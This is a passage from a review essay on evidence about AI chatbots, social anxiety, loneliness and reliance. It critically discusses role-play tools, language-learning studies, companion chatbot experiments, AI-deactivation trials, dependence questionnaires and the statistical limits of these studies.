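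This result is about how people behave with others, so it is more useful here than a questionnaire about the software. It also fits the argument for difficult partners, since people in a conflict are seldom gentle. But it doesn't test that argument, because the control group had no simulated partner rather than a gentle one. People can also handle a conflict more skilfully without being less afraid of it.

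Role-play seems to work better with feedback. *Lilo* also describes IMBUE, a system whose users became more confident and used more of the skills it taught than people who did the same kind of simulation without feedback. A review of randomised trials, *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, describes AI-based training that improved the empathetic responses of autistic adolescents and adults.

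Other studies have measured only what happens in the simulation, or how much people like it. In *Changes in Emotional and Vocal Expression in Job Interview Simulations*, software detected more joy in university students' faces and more happiness in their voices during simulated interviews after they had practised with a chatbot (effect size 0.48 for each). The researchers warn that this isn't evidence of better communication or of success in real interviews. *SocialWise* (2026) describes a role-play system for autistic people. All 34 early users would recommend it, but that doesn't show whether it changed how they talk to other people.

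### Speaking a second language

Language classes are a good place to study whether practice carries over, because students have to speak in front of others every week. Foreign-language anxiety, the fear of using a language one is still learning, is often worst when students speak, since other people hear their mistakes. Like social anxiety, it involves fear of negative evaluation, but language learners do make a lot of mistakes, so practice could make them less anxious by improving their language skills. Socially anxious people speaking their own language often come across better than they think, so they may have less to gain from improving their speaking skills.

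Researchers also study willingness to communicate. *Artificial intelligence-assisted speaking in Spanish as a foreign language* quotes the standard definition for second languages, a "readiness to enter into discourse at a particular time with a specific person". In the model behind this definition, willingness depends most directly on how confident the learner feels at that moment and how much they want to talk to that person. A student can therefore be willing to speak Spanish with a chatbot but not with a classmate, and only willingness to speak with classmates leads to participation in class.

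*The Impact of AI-Assisted Learning on the Agency of Foreign Language Learners*, a meta-analysis, lists a large effect (0.89) on willingness to communicate from a chatbot study of 65 Korean-speaking primary school pupils. If about half the pupils were in each of two groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 1.4, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The meta-analysis also lists two effects of AI-assisted learning on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can manage a task: 0.53 in a study of 65 primary school pupils and 0.27 in one of 83 university students.

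*Cognitive overload in multimedia language learning* pooled eight studies of programmes, not specifically AI-based, that addressed learners' anxiety and emotions. On average, the programmes reduced language anxiety by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.62). A chatbot that reduced it by half a standard deviation would therefore do about as well as methods teachers already have, although it might be cheaper or easier to offer.

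*A study on the correlation between the perception of intelligent college English* found that students with more foreign-language anxiety were less willing to communicate, even in courses that used AI. Confidence in their own ability seemed to matter somewhat more for anxious students than for others, but the difference was only marginally significant, and the data are correlational.

*AI-Assisted Speaking Practice and Human-Directed Communicative Readiness* examines whether learners who practise with AI are readier to speak to people. Its hypothesis is that practice helps partly by lowering speaking anxiety, and that pressure from being evaluated changes how ready learners feel. This is the right question, but the study uses a survey and imagined scenarios, so it can show only what learners expect to do, and people who dread speaking may predict that poorly.

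### A group conversation with two characters

*CONVERSAR* (Bendarkawi, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) studied what learners do in a group conversation. Ten university students in the United States put on an augmented-reality headset in a library and saw two cartoon characters in the room with them. They talked with the characters in Spanish about books for ten minutes, and the language model GPT-4o generated the characters' words. Students held down a button to speak, and if they stayed silent for about three seconds, the characters carried on without them.

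In a survey afterwards, the students rated both the tool and conversation practice with people. They reported less speaking anxiety with the tool, and similar engagement. But the study didn't include practice with people, so the students were comparing ten minutes with a new tool to their memories of classes and other group practice.

The researchers had the characters carry on if a student hesitated, because more fluent speakers often do this to learners in real groups. One student liked the feature because she could leave a question unanswered, "which made it a little bit less stressful". The feature was meant to prepare students for the pressure of group conversation, but it also gave her an easy way to stay quiet.

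One of the researchers counted how often students took a turn and looked for nods, "mm-hm" and other small signs of listening. None of the ten students gave any. They answered the characters but didn't reassure them, presumably because a character, unlike a person, doesn't need it. Someone who practises only with characters could become fluent without practising this part of conversation.

A student quoted by Bendarkawi and colleagues said that talking to the characters encouraged risk-taking because "there's no social backlash", but that it lacked the emotional reward of talking to a human. The researchers didn't follow the students back to class, so it isn't known whether they took more risks there.

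### Help during a real conversation

A model can also help someone while they are talking to another person. In *Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication*, Qin, Peng and colleagues (2026) paired 25 native Chinese speakers with 25 native English speakers for video calls in English. The Chinese speaker described where the figures in a picture should go, and the English speaker moved them. Each pair did this twice, and in one round the Chinese speaker could say or type something in Chinese and get an English translation to read aloud.

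An earlier AI speaking assistant had made some people more anxious because using it left their partners waiting through awkward pauses. The new tool therefore showed the partner a flashing red border around the speaker's video, with the message "Please be patient, I am using a translation tool now". The partner could respond with an emoji or a short note.

The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

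| Rating | Without the tool | With the tool | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's confidence in speaking | 4.54 | 5.64 | below 0.001 |
| Speaker's workload | 4.29 | 3.63 | 0.024 |
| Speaker's anxiety about the interaction | 5.00 | 4.33 | 0.073 |
| The same, for the six weakest speakers | 5.89 | 4.89 | below 0.001 |
| Clarity of speech, as rated by the partner | 4.58 | 5.16 | 0.087 |

The tool did not significantly reduce anxiety across all 25 speakers, although the paper's abstract reports that it reduced anxiety. The reduction was significant only among the six who rated their own English as below average, which is too small a group to support a firm conclusion.

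The researchers' test may have been too strict, though. It treats the two rounds as if different people had taken part, when in fact every speaker did both. Someone who is anxious in one round is usually anxious in the other, and a test that takes this into account is more sensitive:

*t* = 0.667 / √((1.34² + 1.24² − 2 × *r* × 1.34 × 1.24) / 25).

Here 0.667 is the fall in anxiety, 1.34 and 1.24 are the standard deviations with and without the tool, and *r* is the correlation between a person's two ratings. If *r* is 0, *t* is 1.83, the value the researchers report, which is below the 2.06 needed for significance. If *r* is 0.5, *t* is about 2.6, which would be significant. The tool may well have reduced anxiety across the whole group, but the published analysis doesn't establish that it did.

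The alert is especially interesting for social anxiety because it shows the speaker's difficulty to the partner, which is the opposite of a safety behaviour. Thirteen of the 25 partners used the response panel, sending 26 positive emojis and two text messages. One speaker hadn't expected a response and was relieved by the patience of a partner who, unlike a chatbot, could have been irritated. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from these exchanges, because the alert always came with the translations.

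The study also can't show that speakers would feel more confident without the tool. Speakers with below-average English used it nearly nine times in a round, about twice as often as those with good English. Some speakers said they wouldn't want to use the tool in a job interview or a meeting with a tutor, the sort of occasions that make people most anxious.

### Questions that no longer reach classmates

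Asking a question in class also reveals that a student is having difficulty. Qin and colleagues note that people sometimes see asking for help as an admission of inadequacy. A student can type a question into a chatbot without anyone else in the room knowing. One of the students who spoke Spanish with the cartoon characters liked being able to tell them that he didn't know something, whereas in Spanish class, he said, "they don't always stop for you".

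But chatbots may also change how classmates respond to each other. In *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues (2025) found that students often redirected their peers' questions to generative AI instead of helping. Students also reported feeling increasingly isolated and demotivated as the support they got from others broke down.

These are students' own accounts, so they can't show how much contact has fallen or how much of the fall is due to AI. Students might also feel isolated for other reasons and blame the most visible recent change. Still, a small shift in habits on both sides could add up. Suppose students take half of their questions straight to a chatbot, and classmates redirect half of the rest. Then only

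0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

or a quarter of the questions, still lead to a conversation between students.

A socially anxious student could lose more than most when classmates respond to questions by suggesting ChatGPT. The student may spend two weeks working up the courage to ask the person in the next seat how to start an assignment, only to be told to ask ChatGPT. The classmate may mean to help, but someone who expects rejection could easily take this as rejection. A brief, friendly answer would have given the student evidence that asking is safe.

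This could happen even to a student who never uses a chatbot, which makes the harm hard to measure. An experiment that gave chatbots to half the students in a class would miss it, because the other half would still have classmates who told them to ask ChatGPT. Researchers would have to randomly assign whole classes and count the questions students ask each other and their teachers.

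## Studies of everyday chatbot use over weeks

To study how chatbots affect everyday social life, researchers have asked people to start using one, use one in a particular way or stop using one, and have followed them for weeks. Most of these studies measured loneliness or contact with people, and very few measured social anxiety.

### Four weeks with a companion chatbot

*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 176 South Korean university students in the autumn of 2023. The students chatted with Luda Lee, a companion chatbot with the character of a 22-year-old student, and were encouraged to use it at least three times a week. The study had no comparison group.

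| Measure | Start | After four weeks | Fall, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social anxiety (LSAS) | 25.3 | 23.2 | 0.15 |
| Loneliness | 28.0 | 26.4 | 0.14 |
| Negative mood | 23.6 | 21.2 | 0.33 |
| Positive mood | 29.9 | 28.9 | 0.16 |
| Depression | 4.5 | 4.7 | −0.04 |
| General anxiety | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| Stress | 17.2 | 17.1 | 0.02 |

Social anxiety fell by 2.1 points on a 144-point scale. The standard deviation at the start was 14.19, so

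*d* = 2.1 / 14.19 ≈ 0.15.

The untreated waitlist in *Anna vs. Judith* improved by about 0.54 over the same number of weeks. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The Swedish figure is based on SPIN scores from people who had signed up for treatment, while the Korean students started below the usual LSAS threshold of 30 and had much less room to improve. But the waitlist shows that a fall this small can easily happen without a chatbot.

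Regression to the mean could explain more than half of it. Kim and colleagues cite an average LSAS score of 19.2 for Korean university students, and their own figures imply that participants' first and last scores correlated at about 0.8. If the participants were ordinary students who happened to join in an anxious month, their expected second score would be

19.2 + 0.8 × (25.3 − 19.2) ≈ 24.1,

which is a fall of 1.2 points. That average comes from a 2007 study, though, and if students have become more anxious since then, there would be less regression to expect.

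The fall in positive mood also makes the result harder to interpret, because a chatbot that cheered people up should have raised it. Talking to Luda may have made both good and bad moods less intense. Or people may give less extreme answers when they fill in the same questionnaire again, which would lower good and bad scores alike. The depression, general anxiety and stress scores hardly changed, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, although the depression and general anxiety scores started too low to fall far.

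Kim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot relieves loneliness first and social anxiety later, because loneliness had fallen significantly by the second week and social anxiety only by the fourth. This interpretation relies heavily on small differences, since social anxiety had already fallen by 0.9 points at the halfway mark. Students who told the chatbot Luda more about themselves ended up less lonely than others who had started out equally lonely, but the researchers found no such link for social anxiety.

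In their comments, 59 participants mentioned the chatbot's empathy and 54 complained about its poor memory. Thirteen said it messaged them too often, which is a drawback for anyone using it to escape social demands. The study didn't record whether participants spent more or less time with other people.

### From relief to loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early paper on chatbots and loneliness, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube videos. In another of the paper's studies, a companion chatbot reduced loneliness consistently over a week. The benefit seemed to come largely from feeling heard. The *Journal of Consumer Research* has since published the paper.

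Later experiments ran for longer and were less encouraging. In a two-week study of first-year students, using a chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing a one-sentence journal. The study had 296 participants, including a third group who texted a randomly chosen fellow student, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only this third group became less lonely.

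The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, thinks the chatbot conversations lacked this exchange: "you never have the chance to give something back". Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting after the study ended.

For someone with social anxiety, texting a stranger is also a mild form of exposure, because the stranger could find them boring. It would be useful to know whether socially anxious students benefited as much as the others or were more likely to drop out.

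A much larger experiment found that chatbot conversations made people lonelier. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. Fortune (2026) puts the number of participants at 12,365. The people assigned to talk to AI also became less satisfied with life and more depressed than the others, ate more dinners alone, and spent less time in person with friends and family.

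These users still enjoyed the conversations. This is the clearest evidence so far that people can feel comfortable talking to a machine and have a worse social life afterwards. Someone who judged the chatbot by how the conversations felt would have kept using it.

It is uncertain why the conversations had this effect. Fréget told Fortune that some of them may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, the cause might be spending time on one's problems every day, and a diary might have done the same. The control group had no such task, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily attention to one's problems. Clark and Wells's model gives some reason to worry about rumination, because a daily conversation about how lunch went could easily become a post-mortem that the user can continue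 for as long as they like.

Talking to AI may also affect how people feel about the time they spend with others. Techno Sapiens' *New study* describes an experiment by researchers at Oxford and Stanford. Some adults discussed difficult personal situations with an AI model four times a week for three weeks, while others used no AI. Those who talked to AI ended up less satisfied with their interactions with people.

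### Why smaller experiments found no effect

Not every experiment has found harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on participants' social lives or relationships. Participants who attributed more human qualities to the chatbot reported that it had a greater effect on their interactions with friends and family, but this correlation doesn't show that seeing the chatbot as more human caused the greater effect.

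The size of the samples may explain why this study and the French one disagree. With two groups of equal size and *N* people in all, a simple comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of

*d* ≈ 5.6 / √*N*.

The smallest effect that an experiment with 183 people can reliably detect is about 0.41 standard deviations, nearly a medium effect. For the French experiment, with 12,365 people, it is about 0.05. If daily chatbot conversations reduced contact with people by a tenth of a standard deviation, the French experiment would almost certainly detect it and the smaller one would probably miss it. The French result should not be exaggerated, however, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant in a sample that large.

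The most widely cited experiment on the question is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 a day each.

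The researchers measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use. Neither the way participants communicated nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between the groups, and articles based on it may still describe voice as better or worse than text. The revised version, from October 2025, doesn't support such claims.

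Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so this null result doesn't show that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. The experiment compared different kinds of use, with no group that went without a chatbot. If the chatbot had made all nine groups lonelier, or less lonely, by a similar amount, the comparison between them would have looked the same.

Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Dependence and problematic use were also more common among those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it. These are correlations, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week would probably talk to the chatbot more and feel lonelier by the fourth, whatever the chatbot did. The findings therefore fit the compensatory account, in which loneliness leads to heavier use,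 as well as the view that heavy use causes harm.

### Two weeks without AI

By 2026, so many people already used AI that experiments taking it away had become more informative than experiments giving a chatbot to new users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to stop using AI assistants. A randomly chosen half stopped for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

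The participants mostly didn't use AI for company. About 84% said productivity was their most frequent use, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
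| Sense of social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Contact with people in person | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Number of social interactions (daily reports) | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising (daily reports) | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working (daily reports) | −0.05 | 0.576 |

The increase in contact matters more here than the fall in loneliness because it is one of the few randomised results in this field on the third outcome, how much people see of others. However, participants counted their own interactions. The average increase in time spent socialising wasn't significant, but the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

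The effect on loneliness was small. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the *p* value, is about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. In Kim and colleagues' sample, which completed a version of the same 20-item loneliness questionnaire, a tenth of a standard deviation was about one point.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Zhao and colleagues included the one-day break partly to make such guessing less likely. Participants' general mood and well-being didn't improve, which is mildly reassuring, since people trying to give the expected answers would probably have reported feeling better overall.

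More people left the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), perhaps because a full 14 days without AI paid $80 and one day paid $5.71. An analysis that adjusted for this difference gave similar results. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group used AI at some point when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller than that of complete abstinence.

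### Time or habits of asking

An assistant could reduce contact with people by taking up time users would have spent with others, or by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation. Zhao and colleagues' results fit the second explanation somewhat better. If time were the main problem, the people who used AI for the most hours a day should have gained the most from stopping, but daily use made no difference to the effect on loneliness. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and poor estimates could hide a real link between daily use and the benefit of stopping.

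When asked how their social interactions had changed, about 42% of the 14-day group described an improvement, and about the same share described little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or company they would usually have got from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

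Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the other group. Its members reported using AI less, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. If the records are right, the lasting benefit can't have come from staying off ChatGPT. It might have come from renewed habits, such as calling a sister for a recipe, that participants kept up after they started using ChatGPT again. The records cover only people willing to share them, and usage varied so much that the analysis could have missed a moderate difference.

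These findings support the students in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* who felt that classmates had stopped helping one another. They also cast some doubt on the idea that only companion chatbots take the place of contact with people. In both experiments, the people who used AI more had less contact with others, even though the French participants used it for personal conversations and the American participants used it mostly for work.

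Socially anxious people might respond to a ban quite differently. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT how to word an email has to ask a colleague, guess or leave the email unsent. A confident person will often ask, while a socially anxious person may well guess and then worry about it. But the few times socially anxious people do ask could help them more, because each is a small exposure to something they had been using the assistant to avoid.

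An average can hide this kind of split. As an illustration, suppose that one participant in five is highly socially anxious and becomes 0.10 standard deviations lonelier without AI, while the others become 0.15 less lonely. The average effect is

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.15) = −0.10,

exactly what Zhao and colleagues found. Their questionnaires covered loneliness, mood, well-being, psychological needs and social contact, but not social anxiety, so nobody can check. Fang and colleagues' four outcomes didn't include it either.

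### A year with a companion

Researchers can hardly assign people to use a companion chatbot for a year, so studies of that length have to follow people who chose to use one. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and invented mentors. About a year later, 439 of them responded to a second survey.

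After a year, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using their chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots at least partly as companions rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship a year later, and to tell them more about themselves. Casual use seems to become more personal fairly often, at least among people who continue.

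At the second survey, heavier chatbot users spent less time with people in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbot use displacing time with people, but they measured both in the same survey. The same pattern would appear if people used chatbots more after losing touch with friends. Nearly two thirds of the original participants had also dropped out by the second survey, and those who had done well and lost interest may have been the least likely to reply.

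In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether social use of chatbots comes before loneliness or after it. The answer depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict feeling disconnected. Loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other, and answers to a single question also reflect passing moods, which a longer questionnaire averages out.

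### Feeling supported and becoming more anxious

One recent study of this kind did measure social anxiety repeatedly. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart. They answered questions about how supported they felt by AI chatbots, how lonely they were, and how anxious they felt about interacting with people. The analysis, in simplified form, estimates

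anxiety next time = *a* + *b* × anxiety now + *c* × chatbot support now + other terms,

where the other terms include loneliness and depression. A positive *c* means that, of two students who are equally anxious now, the one who feels more supported by chatbots will tend to be more anxious eight weeks later.

Hu found a positive *c* both from the first survey to the second and from the second to the third. More anxious students also tended to be lonelier at the following survey. After accounting for anxiety, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. Feeling supported was therefore associated with less loneliness but more social anxiety, roughly as one would expect if a chatbot provided real comfort and also made it easier to avoid others.

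A positive *c* could also appear if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose two students both score 30 on an anxiety questionnaire. One usually scores 30, while the other usually scores 40 but is having a good week. The second student has been anxious for longer, so she may well have come to rely on chatbots more. Eight weeks later she is back near 40, while the first student is still at 30. The equation would give a positive *c*, although her chatbot had no effect on her. This is regression to the mean again, but here it makes the chatbot look harmful. The equation uses a single score to make the two students comparable, and one score can't fully account for how anxious someone usually is.

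Hu calls the links predictive, not causal. The study didn't measure how often students used chatbots or how often they saw people, so it can't show that they practised conversation less. Teachers also recruited whole classes, and the records no longer show who was in which class. Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, so the results are less certain than their *p* values suggest.

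Among students who felt well supported by friends and family at the start of the study, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later. It did not predict less loneliness among students with little support, the group a chatbot is supposed to help. Hu suggests that well-supported students may use a chatbot to prepare for asking someone for help, while the others have nobody to ask.

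## Surveys and interviews on who relies on chatbots

People with severe social anxiety seem more willing than others to consider using a chatbot to manage it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, surveyed 159 adults in spring 2024 and later interviewed 17 of them. They recruited through their university, and three quarters of the participants were aged 18 to 24. Of the 41 people who scored above 40 on the Social Phobia Inventory, 12 said they would use a chatbot to manage social anxiety and 3 said they would not. Of the 65 who scored 20 or less, 11 would and 16 would not. The rest of each group were open to the possibility.

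The odds of a more favourable answer were about three times as high in the severe groups as among people without social anxiety, after adjusting for how long and how often people had used chatbots. People with mild or moderate symptoms hardly differed from those with none.

The *VChatter* survey suggested the opposite, but its questions were about a partner for practising conversation, whereas Wang and colleagues asked about support, which a person can accept without practising.

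Of the 111 people with signs of social anxiety, only 9 had turned to a chatbot for support and 59 had sought no help of any kind, so most of the answers are predictions about using one. The paper also reports that people who used chatbots very frequently for social anxiety were more willing to use them in future, but this group had only three people.

According to the paper's abstract, people with severe symptoms also tended to trust chatbots more readily. The evidence for this comes from the interviews. The survey analysis compares willingness across levels of severity, and trust across levels of willingness (a correlation of 0.30), so it doesn't test whether trust rises with severity. Severely anxious people could be willing to try a chatbot because they have run out of other options, without trusting it any more than others do.

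### What people say about not being judged

In those interviews, people with severe symptoms mostly talked about how the chatbot made them feel. One said, "I would even rehearse my words before meeting my therapist", but felt no need to with a chatbot. Another gave the chatbot a name, told it they were friends, and found it cheered them up "almost like an older sister". Several had met therapists who dismissed their problems or relied on stereotypes, and one of these participants rated chatbots "slightly better than a bad psychotherapist".

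People with milder symptoms cared more about whether the chatbot was reliable. They complained that it invented references, had a poor memory and tended to sort situations into one of two categories. One objected that with a chatbot "you are the controller of the answer", whereas a human therapist can push back.

A chatbot that gives way whenever the user disagrees is unlikely to seem judgmental, which may explain some of the comfort users feel. It is also unlikely to change their minds.

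A chatbot can still feel safe when it challenges its users, though. *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (Held, Pridgen and colleagues, 2025) tested a program designed to question users' beliefs. The user talks to an AI therapist, which asks for evidence for and against a belief. Two other AI agents, hidden from the user, supervise the dialogue and rate whether the belief is changing. The researchers gave 61 American adults free access for four weeks and then interviewed them.

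Many users said they felt unjudged, and most of them attributed this to talking to an AI. One, who described themselves as private, said, "I love the aspect of it not being a real person." Others found the program's constant questions tedious or wanted straight answers. The program kept some friction that ordinary chatbots lack, but users apparently didn't feel judged by its questions.

One participant had started to anticipate the program's questions and no longer felt a need to open it, saying "this is what it's going to tell me anyway". This is consistent with having learned a skill. But it is one person's account, and participants used the program fewer than seven times on average, so the study was unlikely to detect dependence.

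Participants' social anxiety fell by 0.87 points on a scale from 3 to 15 (*d* = 0.25), but the study had no control group. The waitlist group in *Anna vs. Judith* improved more, although the participants in this study weren't selected for social anxiety and most had less room to improve.

Interviews like these are good evidence of what people value in chatbots, but they don't reliably show how common those views are, because people who find chatbots cold or unsettling are less likely to volunteer to use one for a month.

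### What dependence questionnaires ask

Researchers worry about this kind of comfort mainly because people might come to depend on it. They have produced many questionnaires about such dependence since 2024. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) compares ten of them, which have similar names but measure at least three different things.

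| What the questionnaire measures | What it asks about | Who could score high without being harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Failed attempts to cut down, discomfort without the chatbot, interference with life | Few people, if they answer accurately |
| Reliance | Using chatbots for information, emotional support and everyday decisions | Someone who uses a chatbot all day at work |
| Attachment | Closeness to the chatbot, worry about losing it, or wariness of getting close | Someone who is fond of a companion and also has friends |

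Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, measured loss of control with five statements adapted from a questionnaire on social media addiction, such as "I tried to cut down on the use of AI chatbots but failed". Shen and colleagues measured reliance with the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale and warn that a high score doesn't imply addiction or harm.

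The same person could easily score high on one measure and low on the other. A programmer who consults ChatGPT about every decision but forgets about it at weekends would score high on reliance and low on loss of control. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for twenty minutes a night, and has twice deleted and reinstalled the app, might score low on reliance and high on loss of control.

The statements in a questionnaire also affect what it correlates with. Yao and colleagues dropped a statement about using the technology to forget personal problems, reasoning that people use chatbots mainly to communicate and find information. They measured escapism separately, with statements such as "I think AI chatbots help me forget about troubles and pressures", and found that it predicted problematic use. Part of that result would have been circular if they had kept the original statement in their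 measure of problematic use.

The reliance scale has a milder version of this problem, because it counts getting emotional support from a chatbot as dependence. Socially anxious people often have fewer people to confide in, so some of the link between social anxiety and "dependence" may only reflect where they go for support.

The average scores are another reason for caution, because a score that the average participant reaches can't by itself identify a disorder. Yao and colleagues' 563 participants averaged 3.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the typical user leaned slightly towards agreeing that their use was problematic. The researchers recruited through social media and online technology forums, which may have raised the average by attracting heavy users.

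### How closely anxiety and reliance go together

In Shen and colleagues' survey, social anxiety and reliance on chatbots had a correlation of 0.62, so differences in social anxiety statistically account for just under 40% of the variation in reliance. This is a strong correlation for two questionnaires about different things.

Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between social anxiety and problematic chatbot use. When they controlled for self-esteem, escapism and how absorbed people became in chatting, the coefficient for social anxiety fell to 0.15. (Its *t* statistic of 2.32 implies a *p* value of about 0.02, not the 0.001 in the paper's table.) The coefficient for self-esteem was larger in size, at −0.28, with lower self-esteem linked to more problematic use.

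The non-significant result in Sun and colleagues' survey looks less contradictory beside the unadjusted correlation of 0.31 between social anxiety and intending to use an AI companion. That link shrank to 0.07 (*p* = 0.062) after the researchers adjusted for people's opinions of the companion, including how useful they found it. Socially anxious participants also tended to find companions more useful. If that is why they want one, adjusting for usefulness removes part of the link the study set out to measure.

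*How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI* (Hu, Mao and Kim, 2023), an earlier survey of Chinese users, also found that more anxious people reported more problematic use. It appeared online four months after the release of ChatGPT, so participants had probably used older systems. The link was stronger among people who saw the chatbot as having more of a mind. This fits better with the idea that anxious people want a safer kind of company than with the idea that chatbots appeal to them because nobody is there to form an opinion of them.

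The words "leads to" in that title imply a causal direction, as does PsyPost's headline, *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent*. But PsyPost also notes that the study's design can't establish cause and effect.

### One correlation, three explanations

Suppose that a survey finds a correlation of 0.62 between social anxiety and reliance, as Shen and colleagues did. With both scores measured in standard deviations, any of these could be true:

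- Anxiety causes reliance: reliance = 0.62 × anxiety + other influences.
- Reliance causes anxiety: anxiety = 0.62 × reliance + other influences.
- Isolation causes both: anxiety and reliance each = 0.79 × isolation + other influences.

If isolation causes both anxiety and reliance, their correlation is 0.79 × 0.79 ≈ 0.62. The survey results would be the same under all three explanations, but the effects of using chatbots less would differ.

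| Explanation | Correlation in the survey | Change in anxiety if people cut their reliance by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety causes reliance | 0.62 | None |
| Reliance causes anxiety | 0.62 | Falls by 0.62 standard deviations |
| Isolation causes both | 0.62 | None |

More than one of these could be true. Compensatory use, in which lonely or anxious people turn to chatbots for what they lack elsewhere, would produce the first pattern or the last. A larger survey would only estimate the same 0.62 more precisely, so researchers have to run experiments to tell the explanations apart. In the MIT and OpenAI experiment, the kind of chatbot use people were assigned had no detectable effect on dependence.

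Most of these papers try to get further with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Shen and colleagues asked whether socially anxious people are less resilient partly because they rely on chatbots. They multiplied two coefficients: the link from anxiety to reliance, and the link from reliance to resilience among people who are equally anxious. The result was

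0.601 × (−0.117) ≈ −0.070,

with a 95% confidence interval from −0.120 to −0.022. That is about a ninth of the total association between anxiety and resilience, and it is statistically significant.

The calculation takes the order of events as given, however, and a different order works just as well. Perhaps anxious people are less resilient, and less resilient people then lean on chatbots more. One can check this using the correlations that Shen and colleagues report: 0.623 between anxiety and reliance, −0.718 between anxiety and resilience, and −0.525 between reliance and resilience. Among equally anxious people, the standardised link from resilience to reliance is

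(−0.525 + 0.623 × 0.718) / (1 − 0.718²) ≈ −0.160,

and the indirect link from anxiety to reliance through resilience is

−0.718 × (−0.160) ≈ 0.115.

The original indirect link was about −0.08 in the same standardised units, so the reversed link is somewhat larger. It would also be significant, because the test that matters is whether reliance and resilience are related among equally anxious people, and that test gives the same *t* value (2.84, ignoring the sign) whichever of the two comes first. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit the reverse order too.

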